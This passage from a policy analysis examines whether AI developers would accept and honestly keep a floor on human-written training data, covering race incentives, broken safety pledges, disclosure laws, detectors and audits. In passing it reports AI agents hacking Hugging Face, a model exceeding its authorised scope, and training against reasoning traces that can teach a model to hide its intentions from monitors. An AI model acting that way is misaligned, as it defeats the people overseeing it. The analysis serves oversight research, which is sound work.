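Trust makes no difference in the game as set out above, because the best choice doesn't depend on what the rival does. It starts to matter if a lone rule-breaker gains less than the lone complier loses. If *b* = 2 and *c* = 1 as before, but the complier loses 3 while its rival gains only 0.5, perhaps because the other customers go elsewhere, then a developer gets 3 if both comply and 2.5 if it alone breaks the rule. It would rather comply if it is more than 80% sure its rival will too. It needs to be that sure because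 complying alone still leaves it at −2. In this version, a believable promise to comply could replace a fine.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar split in a more realistic model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the best model is ahead of safety, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When that risk is low, racing is stable and lasting restraint is not. When it is intermediate, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. When it is high, only restraint is stable.

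Competing developers may agree to slow down only if the risk of disaster is very high. Suppose profits grow at 50% a year when both firms race, and safety advances at 60% of racing speed. Slowing to the pace of safety cuts profit growth to 30%. If racing carries a constant risk, the two firms are better off slowing down together only if that risk is at least 0.2 a year, or about an 18% chance of disaster within a year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and a firm that cared about everyone else's losses would slow down at a lower risk. On the firms' profits alone, a floor on human data that took one percentage point off profit growth would need to cut the annual risk by only about one point.

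Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a model, since a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues had concluded that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. The findings probably differ because each developer in the older analysis chooses only once, so it can use information to cut corners but not to punish a rival later. A floor on human data would apply to one AI model after another, which is closer to the situation Fudenberg and Koh analyze.

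Some researchers reject the view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a competitor's own interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring smaller rewards than people expect. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that competitors may race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

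Much of this dispute is about *b*, which depends on how much one developer's own restraint reduces the risk. Even for an enormous catastrophe, *b* can be close to zero if the developer believes that its rivals will cause the catastrophe anyway.

### How short the leads are

Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. The three-week delay from needing a tenth more compute would use up less than a fifth of that lead, while the five-month delay from needing twice the compute would use up all of it. The loss *r* probably jumps once the lead is gone, because customers who want the best model can then switch to an open-weight one.

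Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called a six-week margin "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model*.

But a leader that slows down also slows its followers, because they learn from its models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. It also cites a calculation by the think tank IFP that America's advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation from American models cuts that lead by about half. If American developers held back their models for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that *r* is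 smaller than the delay alone implies.

Distillation also means that a floor would hurt some developers more than others. The outputs that followers train on are synthetic data, so a strict floor in post-training would take away one of their main ways of catching up. A leader might welcome such a rule because it would hurt its competitors more. A follower would have strong reason to refuse it, or to sign and then cheat.

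### Two pledges that did not last

The closest precedent for a floor is OpenAI's pledge of July 2023. The company promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "Superalignment" team that would work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Like a floor, the pledge reserved a minimum share of a valuable input for safety.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got the compute. Quartz, citing press reports, adds that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The *New Yorker* later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI did not immediately reply to Quartz. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the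 *New Yorker* only that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects."

The wording of the pledge left room for argument. If OpenAI's compute grew fivefold in the following year, a fifth of the original amount would be only 4% of the new total. So the reported 1% to 2% may fall short of the pledge by less than it seems, depending on which total the *New Yorker*'s sources meant. A minimum share for human data would invite the same dispute if it were unclear which total the share was measured against.

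The pledge would not have delayed OpenAI much, either. A developer that gives up a fifth of its compute needs 1.25 times as much to do the same work. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a delay of about seven weeks, and less if the pledge covered only the compute OpenAI already had. By these accounts, a leading developer did not accept even that delay to keep a public promise. Outsiders could not check the share, and OpenAI faced no penalty for missing it.

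Anthropic changed its pledge openly. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy used to define capability levels and the safeguards each required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that commitment and added an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. The appendix remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July.

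Anthropic's stated reason was competition. In the new policy, quoted by *PC Gamer*, it warned that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

In the game, complying alone still makes the world a little safer, but Anthropic's policy suggests that a lone pause could make it more dangerous, because the careful developer would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. This argument is plausible for a long pause, though it is also convenient for a company with products to sell, and outsiders can't easily test it. It applies poorly to a mild floor, which would leave a careful developer at or near the front.

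Other fields offer examples of both caution and haste. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes the Asilomar conference of 1975, which did much to keep research on DNA technologies from getting ahead of what was known about their risks. It contrasts this with Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. AI developers today seem more like aircraft makers than like the biologists of 1975.

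### The restraint of 2026

OpenAI gave up training time in 2026. Fortune reported in August that it had paused training for two weeks after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Associated Press reported that it paused training of its latest models in September. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

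These decisions are weaker evidence that developers would accept a floor than they first appear. OpenAI's own systems had misbehaved, and it would have borne much of the harm if they had done so again, so it had a large private benefit from stopping, besides any benefit to others. A drift in values over several generations of models would give no such warning. The restraint was also fairly short. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December.

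Developers also offered to slow down together. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the letter's central point was that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Altman agreed, that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right," and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay a path forward. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls and an external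 auditor.

The executives gave up very little by agreeing, and product launches continued. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists a new Anthropic model and a new OpenAI interface on the same day in early October. But the Anthropic model was small and cheap, so its release doesn't show that the company was still developing more capable models at full speed.

A better test is the promise by Anthropic and OpenAI to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Both companies give some evaluators access, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not had the full access promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. So developers may only partly keep even a promise that would barely reduce capability.

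The strongest evidence against the game's pessimistic conclusion came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says that Amodei ruled out a safety incident as the cause. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, but it accepted a delay about as long as the one OpenAI had reportedly avoided.

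Some of the benefit was private here too. Part of the extra time was for protecting the model's weights, which are among the company's most valuable property. Anthropic had also listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, and investors may value a reputation for caution. Still, a competitor concerned only with the short term would not have taken the extra time.

The announcement also gives a hint of how much *r* matters. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic would try alone. These figures come from only one company, and it is easier to propose a delay than to carry one out.

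### Would a floor be easier to accept than a pause?

Developers should find a moderate floor in pretraining much easier to accept than a pause, because it reduces capability only slightly and lets them keep training and releasing models. A high floor in post-training would reduce capability most in mathematics and code, where developers compete hardest, so it looks more like the dilemma with *c* = 1 and *r* = 3.

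*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer stops certain work, other developers stop related work, and all of them resume once they have adequate safeguards. Stopping the rivals as well removes most of *r*. Unlike such a pause, a floor has no natural trigger or end. It applies to every model, and its cost can grow over time.

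Developers are therefore most likely to accept a promise that requires no immediate sacrifice. Anthropic's old commitment to pause, for example, required none until a model reached the threshold without the safeguards. A floor set below the share that developers already use would also require no change at first. Their commitment would be tested years later, when the floor began to restrict training and each new model gave them another reason to lower it.

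A floor's bigger disadvantage is that its benefit is unproven. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI knew what to fix, whereas a developer asked to use more human data may see nothing wrong with its models. Measuring how much a floor improves safety might persuade developers more than reducing the capability they would lose.

### What law, customers and treaties could change

A law can remove the competitive disadvantage of restraint by applying to every developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for legislation on these grounds, and InfoCom reports his view that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. If breaking a human-data floor were worth $500 million to a developer, after subtracting its own share of the lost safety, and a regulator caught one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion to deter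 it.

No such law is close. Amodei's five principles for legislation cover risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI systems improving their successors, and the overall pace of development, but none sets a rule for training data. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. Some opponents want stricter legislation. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. American legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) suggests this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

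A government could also pay developers to comply. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) considers using the price of compute to offset the cost of safety. If a floor raised a developer's compute needs by 10%, a discount of about 9% would cover the extra cost. Training would still take weeks longer unless the developer could also get more processors.

Customers and staff can reward a developer that complies. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top." He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game, this reward is an extra benefit only for the developer that complies, and like the expected fine, it has to exceed c + r − b. It could be enough for a mild floor. But customers can't tell from a model's answers how much of its training data people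 wrote, so they would need an auditor's certificate to reward a developer for it.

An agreement between the United States and China looks further off than a national law. In September the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November, a planned mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents was still not working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation." The two governments are unlikely to start inspecting each other's training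 data when they have not yet set up a warning system.

A mild floor may not need a treaty. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down somewhat and keep its lead, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation. A few weeks' delay is small compared with a seven-month lead. A strict post-training floor that applied only to American developers would be much riskier, because it could delay them by months while Chinese developers remained free to train on the outputs of American models. An agreement that also bound Chinese developers would remove that disadvantage, but they might have the most to lose by accepting it.

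## Could the human share erode unnoticed?

A developer could report the same human share every year while the true share fell, and outsiders would probably not notice. Models wrote or edited some of the text on about a quarter of web pages, and some people use chatbots to complete paid writing tasks. Neither the European Union nor California requires developers to publish their human share. Available technical checks are better at showing which text a model trained on than at showing who wrote it.

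### Drift and evasion

The human share can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. Model-written pages spread across the web, contractors start using chatbots, or an engineer improves a data-cleaning tool until it rewrites whole sentences. Everyone involved may believe that the training data still meets the floor. A developer that knows the floor is making its models less capable can also evade it deliberately, by choosing definitions, records or training settings that keep the official figure high.

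Mistakes and deliberate evasion need different remedies. A developer that wants to keep its floor will welcome a better measurement, but one trying to escape the floor will look for whatever the measurement misses. Fines can deter evasion if inspectors catch enough of it, but they can't correct a mistake that nobody knows about. Some cases fall between the two, such as a developer that suspects its web text is contaminated but has little reason to look closely because the answer could oblige it to buy more human data.

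### Web text that models wrote

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current measurement. It uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and corrects for the errors of AI-text detectors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. That share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If it keeps rising at the later rate, it will pass 30% by the middle of 2027.

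Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a much lower figure than Visokay and colleagues, even though it used one of their two detectors, Open Pangram. According to The Next Web (2026), Pew found signs of AI authorship on roughly 10% of the pages it sampled in July 2026. A likely reason for the gap is that Visokay and colleagues counted pages that a model had only edited, and they also corrected for AI text that the detectors missed. Pew's restriction to English pages can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

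Both figures include pages from before ChatGPT, and a developer adding recent text faces a higher share of AI writing. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes a study by Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University that found a similar share among new websites. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that the marketing company Graphite found about half of new articles were AI-generated.

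| Source | Text counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in August 2026, any language | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | All English pages in July 2026 | About 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages published since ChatGPT | Over a third |
| Imperial College and others | New English websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New articles since November 2024 | About half |

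How much AI text reaches a model depends on which pages the developer chooses. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 11.6% of pages on the most widely linked sites contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least linked ones, such as those of small businesses. In Pew's 2026 samples, the share was about 10% on .com addresses and about 1% on .edu and .gov. A developer that favours university and government sites may therefore collect much less AI text than the average suggests. But a filter that selects for tidy, explanatory prose might favour model-written pages over human ones. None of these studies measured how much AI text remains after a developer's own filtering.

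A developer could avoid most of the problem by using only archived pages from before 2022, but it would lose the recent facts that make human text worth buying to improve capability.

### Contractors who use AI

People write some of the answers and make many of the judgments used in post-training, often through companies that recruit workers online. A worker paid by the task can finish faster by pasting the task into a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions.

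The 34% counts everyone who reported using a chatbot, whether once or every time, so it doesn't measure the share of answers that models wrote. If those people used one for half of their answers, 17% of answers would be affected. The true number of users could also be higher, because people may not want to admit using one. No comparable figure seems to be public for the doctors, lawyers and programmers whom AI developers hire, and they may behave differently from people filling in surveys.

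Ordinary quality control may not help. A reviewer who marks answers for accuracy and clarity could easily prefer a chatbot's, and would then send more work to the people who use one. Judgments are even harder to check than written answers, because a worker who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice leaves no text for a detector to examine. The developer then mistakes the chatbot's opinion for a human preference.

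Some developers openly allow AI assistance. Skywork's annotators, for example, used language models to help them verify labels. This can produce better labels, but they are no longer strictly human data. The choice of model also matters, because traits passed most reliably between closely related models in the experiments on inheritance. A company whose raters consult its own chatbot may therefore bring back the influence that a floor is meant to limit.

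### How 60% becomes 33%

Suppose a developer labels 60% of its training mix as human, but models wrote 20% of that text and another 25% of it is rephrased data.

| What counts as human | Share of the whole mix |
|---|---|
| Everything with the human label | 60% |
| The same text without the model-written part (60 × 0.20 = 12 points) | 48% |
| The same text without the rephrased part either (60 × 0.25 = 15 points) | 33% |

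The official figure is 10 points above a 50% floor, while the true one is 17 points below it. This could happen without anyone lying. The first loss could come entirely from a recent web crawl, and the second from a cleaning tool that changes so gradually that no single step looks like a switch from human to synthetic data. The tool might begin by removing menus and repairing broken lines, then correct the grammar, and eventually have a model rewrite the page.

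The human share of all training data can also fall if most of the human text is in pretraining and post-training grows. In the invented run with 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 0.1 trillion of post-training data, people wrote 60% of the pretraining tokens and 59% of the total. If post-training grew to 10 trillion tokens with the same composition, the human share of the total would drop to about 31%, but a developer that publishes only the pretraining figure would still report 60%. Post-training could grow this much just because reinforcement learning works well, even if nobody intended to weaken the floor.

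Finally, human text can be in the dataset but have little effect on the model. Training adjusts a model's weights to make each piece of text more likely, and a developer can multiply the adjustments from some text by a smaller number. If human text makes up a fraction *h* of the tokens and gets a weight *w*, while everything else gets a weight of 1, then its share of the total weight is

effective human share = wh / (wh + 1 − h)

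With the true share of 33% and a weight of one half, the result is about 20%.

An engineer could adopt a standard training method for good reasons and erode the human share without thinking about the floor. In supervised fine-tuning, developers commonly train the model to predict the answer but not the question. If a doctor writes a case description of 2,000 tokens and a model writes an answer of the same length, half of the tokens are human, but the student isn't trained to produce any of them. The PriFT method of fine-tuning favours text that is already likely under the pretrained model, so human solutions would usually get less weight.

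### What the EU asks developers to publish

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form developers must use for the summary required by the AI Act. The form covers every stage of training, but it doesn't require developers to give the share of human data or of any other kind. Point 22 explicitly exempts them from disclosing the exact mix. For text, they only select one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

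In the section on synthetic data, the developer states whether it created any to train the model, what type it was (text or images, for example), and which models produced it. Two developers with 17 trillion training tokens each could give identical answers even if one used 1% synthetic text and the other 99%.

The definitions are also ambiguous. The section doesn't cover using AI to "clean or enrich data", and the examples given are minor additions such as descriptions of images. Rephrased web pages should probably count as synthetic, because the new model trains directly on another model's words, but a developer could argue that rewriting a messy page is cleaning it. The section also refers to the outputs of "another AI model", so it's unclear whether a model's own attempts in reinforcement learning count as synthetic.

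A reader couldn't calculate the human share even by adding up every answer on the form. Developers also report public synthetic datasets together with other public datasets, and they list human-labelled data under "other sources" and describe it in their own words.

The EU can at least enforce the duty to publish. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its AI Office has been able to act against developers that haven't published a summary since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

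Early compliance was patchy. In the first week of enforcement, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, only one of them from a Chinese developer, and 20 more models that the group believed should have had one. Most of the summaries earned a C for transparency and did worse on usefulness, and some described synthetic data unclearly despite the dedicated questions about it. Most developers who named Common Crawl as a source didn't say which version they had used. That omission is serious for a human-data floor because a crawl from 2021 contains almost no model-written text, while one from August 2026 contains a lot.

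The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that more than 30 of them went to companies that had published no detailed summary and had not taken part in informal talks. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) says instead that there were more than 30 requests in total, including those about safety. These requests come before any formal proceedings.

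Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office also launched a whistleblower tool. If the EU ever adopted a floor, this tool could be one of the better defences against evasion, since several employees would probably have to know about the evasion. It would do little against drift, because nobody inside the company would know of anything to report.

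### California's AB 2013

California's law applies to generative AI systems that people in the state can use. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a court's description of the law as requiring developers to post a "high-level summary of the datasets" on their websites, covering twelve topics. Developers must say whether they used synthetic data generation, and may add what the data was for. They must also give the number of data points, but can use general ranges. Like the EU template, the law doesn't require a figure for the human share.

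The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to stop California from enforcing it. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* says the company relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. In March, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed.

The appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's arguments at a hearing on 18 November, reports Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They pointed to recent decisions in which their court had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

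The case matters for a floor even though AB 2013 doesn't set one. If a court decided that developers can't be made to publish a general summary, a law requiring them to publish an exact human share would be even harder to defend. A state could still try to have a regulator inspect the figure in private.

### What detectors can and can't measure

An outsider with a copy of the training data could run a detector on it. Detectors make two kinds of mistake. They miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, so the share they flag is

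flagged share = true AI share × detection rate + true human share × false-alarm rate

Suppose models wrote 24% of a collection, and the detector catches 80% of their text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. It will flag 0.24 × 0.80 + 0.76 × 0.02, or about 21%, of the collection. An auditor who knows both error rates can calculate the original 24% from the flagged share.

But the error rates change with the text. Visokay and colleagues found that one detector, Binoculars, caught only 15% of the AI text in a test set covering several languages other than English. A detector that weak, with the same false-alarm rate as in the example, would flag just 5% of the collection. Binoculars wrongly flagged more human pages than Open Pangram on .gov and .edu addresses, but fewer on .com. Running several detectors doesn't always solve the problem, since Open Pangram and its commercial relative, Pangram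 4, made errors too similar for Pangram 4 to serve as an independent check.

Even after corrections, the researchers' estimates of the model-written share for 2019 ranged from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how widely linked the sites were. Hardly anyone was publishing model-written pages then, so most of what they measured is probably error. A detector can show that a human share is far from the official figure, but it couldn't settle a dispute over two or three percentage points.

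Detectors are still useful for cleaning a dataset. In the example, removing every flagged document would cut the AI share of the remaining text from 24% to about 6%, while losing 2% of the human text. This gives developers a cheap way to counter drift. But a developer trying to evade detection could run the same detector first and keep only the synthetic text that passes, so an auditor who later used it would find almost nothing. Detectors also need enough text to analyze. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters, and a rating or a short answer is much shorter than that.

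### Records and proofs of training

It might be better for the developer to record where text comes from when acquiring it. The developer would log each file's source, date and author, along with a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single letter changes the hash. If the developer signs the log and deposits it with an outside body, the developer can't later replace a file or alter its recorded history without detection.

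Such a log is most convincing for old text. If a library or web archive recorded a file's hash in 2020, no recent model wrote that file. For new text, the log only preserves what somebody claimed at the time. A contractor who used a chatbot can sign a statement that they didn't, and the log will preserve that statement as securely as a true one. A provenance record is therefore only as accurate as its first entry, and nobody seems to have measured how often those entries are wrong for AI training data.

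A log also doesn't prove that the developer trained on the files it lists. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a way to check this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives a verifier its training data, its code and a series of saved copies of the model. The verifier then repeats some stretches of training and checks whether each result matches the next saved copy. A model is also temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so if a saved copy shows no such improvement on the batch that supposedly came just before it, the developer's account is probably false.

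In the paper's experiments, these checks caught many kinds of cheating, including every attack known from earlier research on a related method. Small amounts of undeclared data are harder to catch. This should matter less for enforcing a floor than for detecting a back door in a model, because a developer would need to misreport a large part of its data to gain much capability.

Processors also round numbers slightly differently, so a repeated stretch of training rarely matches the original exactly, and a verifier that tolerates small differences could miss some cheating. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got exact matches across three types of Nvidia processor, but their largest model was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters.

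Another line of work would let a developer prove that it trained correctly without showing anyone the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports a method that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving as many steps as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero would take 108 days for the image model, and R1-Zero has about 67,000 times as many parameters.

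If these methods reached full scale, they could expose some kinds of erosion that detectors can't. Repeating a stretch of training would show how much weight the developer gave to supposedly human text, how often it used that text, and at which stage. But even a perfect proof that a model trained on a certain web page wouldn't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote the page.

### When developers broke their own rules by accident

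Developers have already departed from their own training rules without noticing. The clearest cases involve reasoning traces. Researchers want to read these traces to find out whether a model intends to misbehave, so many think developers should keep them away from whatever scores the model during reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good and hides its intentions.

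Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning traces of Claude Mythos Preview to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that the same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces. The public learned of the 8% because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report on Mythos. Redwood praised the disclosure but argued that the earlier error should have led the company to prevent the later one.

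In an older model, Opus 4, the exposure seems to have come from confusion over whether Anthropic wanted to avoid it. A human-data floor could fail the same way if teams weren't told that it applied to them.

OpenAI made a similar mistake and found it in a more encouraging way. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of error automatically and ran it on past training. The scan showed that some scoring models had access to the reasoning traces. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty scorer handled 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that the error probably had little effect on how well people can monitor the models, and Redwood mostly agreed.

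These cases suggest that small random checks can catch large mistakes cheaply. If an error affects a fraction *p* of the episodes, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview and related models | 8% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% | Less than 1% |

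Redwood Research guesses that the 8% error should have taken a few hours to notice, and a process to prevent such errors a couple of weeks to build, though it admits it is speculating about how Anthropic works. The error still persisted across three models, probably because many teams were building training tasks in parallel and no one was responsible for checking them all. Training data for a large model comes from at least that many sources.

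A fall in the human share would be harder to spot than a misplaced reasoning trace. Anyone who reads the scorer's input can see whether a trace is there, but reading a web page doesn't reliably show whether a person wrote it. Redwood expects accidents to become more likely as developers hand more of their work to AI systems, which may miss such problems or even cause them on purpose. If models come to choose and clean their successors' training data, fewer people will be able to notice the human share shrinking.

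### Auditors inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, though evaluators have so far had less. An auditor with full access could check a human share far better than anyone without it, by drawing 400 documents at random from the text labelled human and tracing each one to its web address, crawl date or contractor. If 20% of that text were synthetic and the auditor classified every document correctly, the estimate would usually be within 4 percentage points of the true figure.

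An auditor with inside access could do some of that classification easily. They could compare a training file with the original page to see whether a model has rewritten it, and read the training code to see how much weight each dataset gets. They could also ask for the human share of each training stage separately. Recent web pages and contractors' answers would still be hard to classify, because the company's own records may be wrong about who wrote them. The auditor might have to interview contractors, or watch some of them work, to estimate how many use chatbots.

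The agreements promised in 2026 were not about data, and an evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities may have no reason to open the training files. An auditor checking a minimum human share would need written authority to inspect those files and the right to choose the samples, because a developer that chose them could easily show the auditor its cleanest ones.

Secrecy would limit what the public learned. When OpenAI asked Redwood Research to comment on its accident, OpenAI answered most of the important questions but withheld the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research considered this the most important omission, because even a tiny fraction of a huge training run could be enough to change a model. It judged the evidence reasonable for readers who trusted OpenAI, but not for those who assumed the worst. An embedded auditor could see such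 figures and publish only whether the developer met the floor. That would protect most trade secrets, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.
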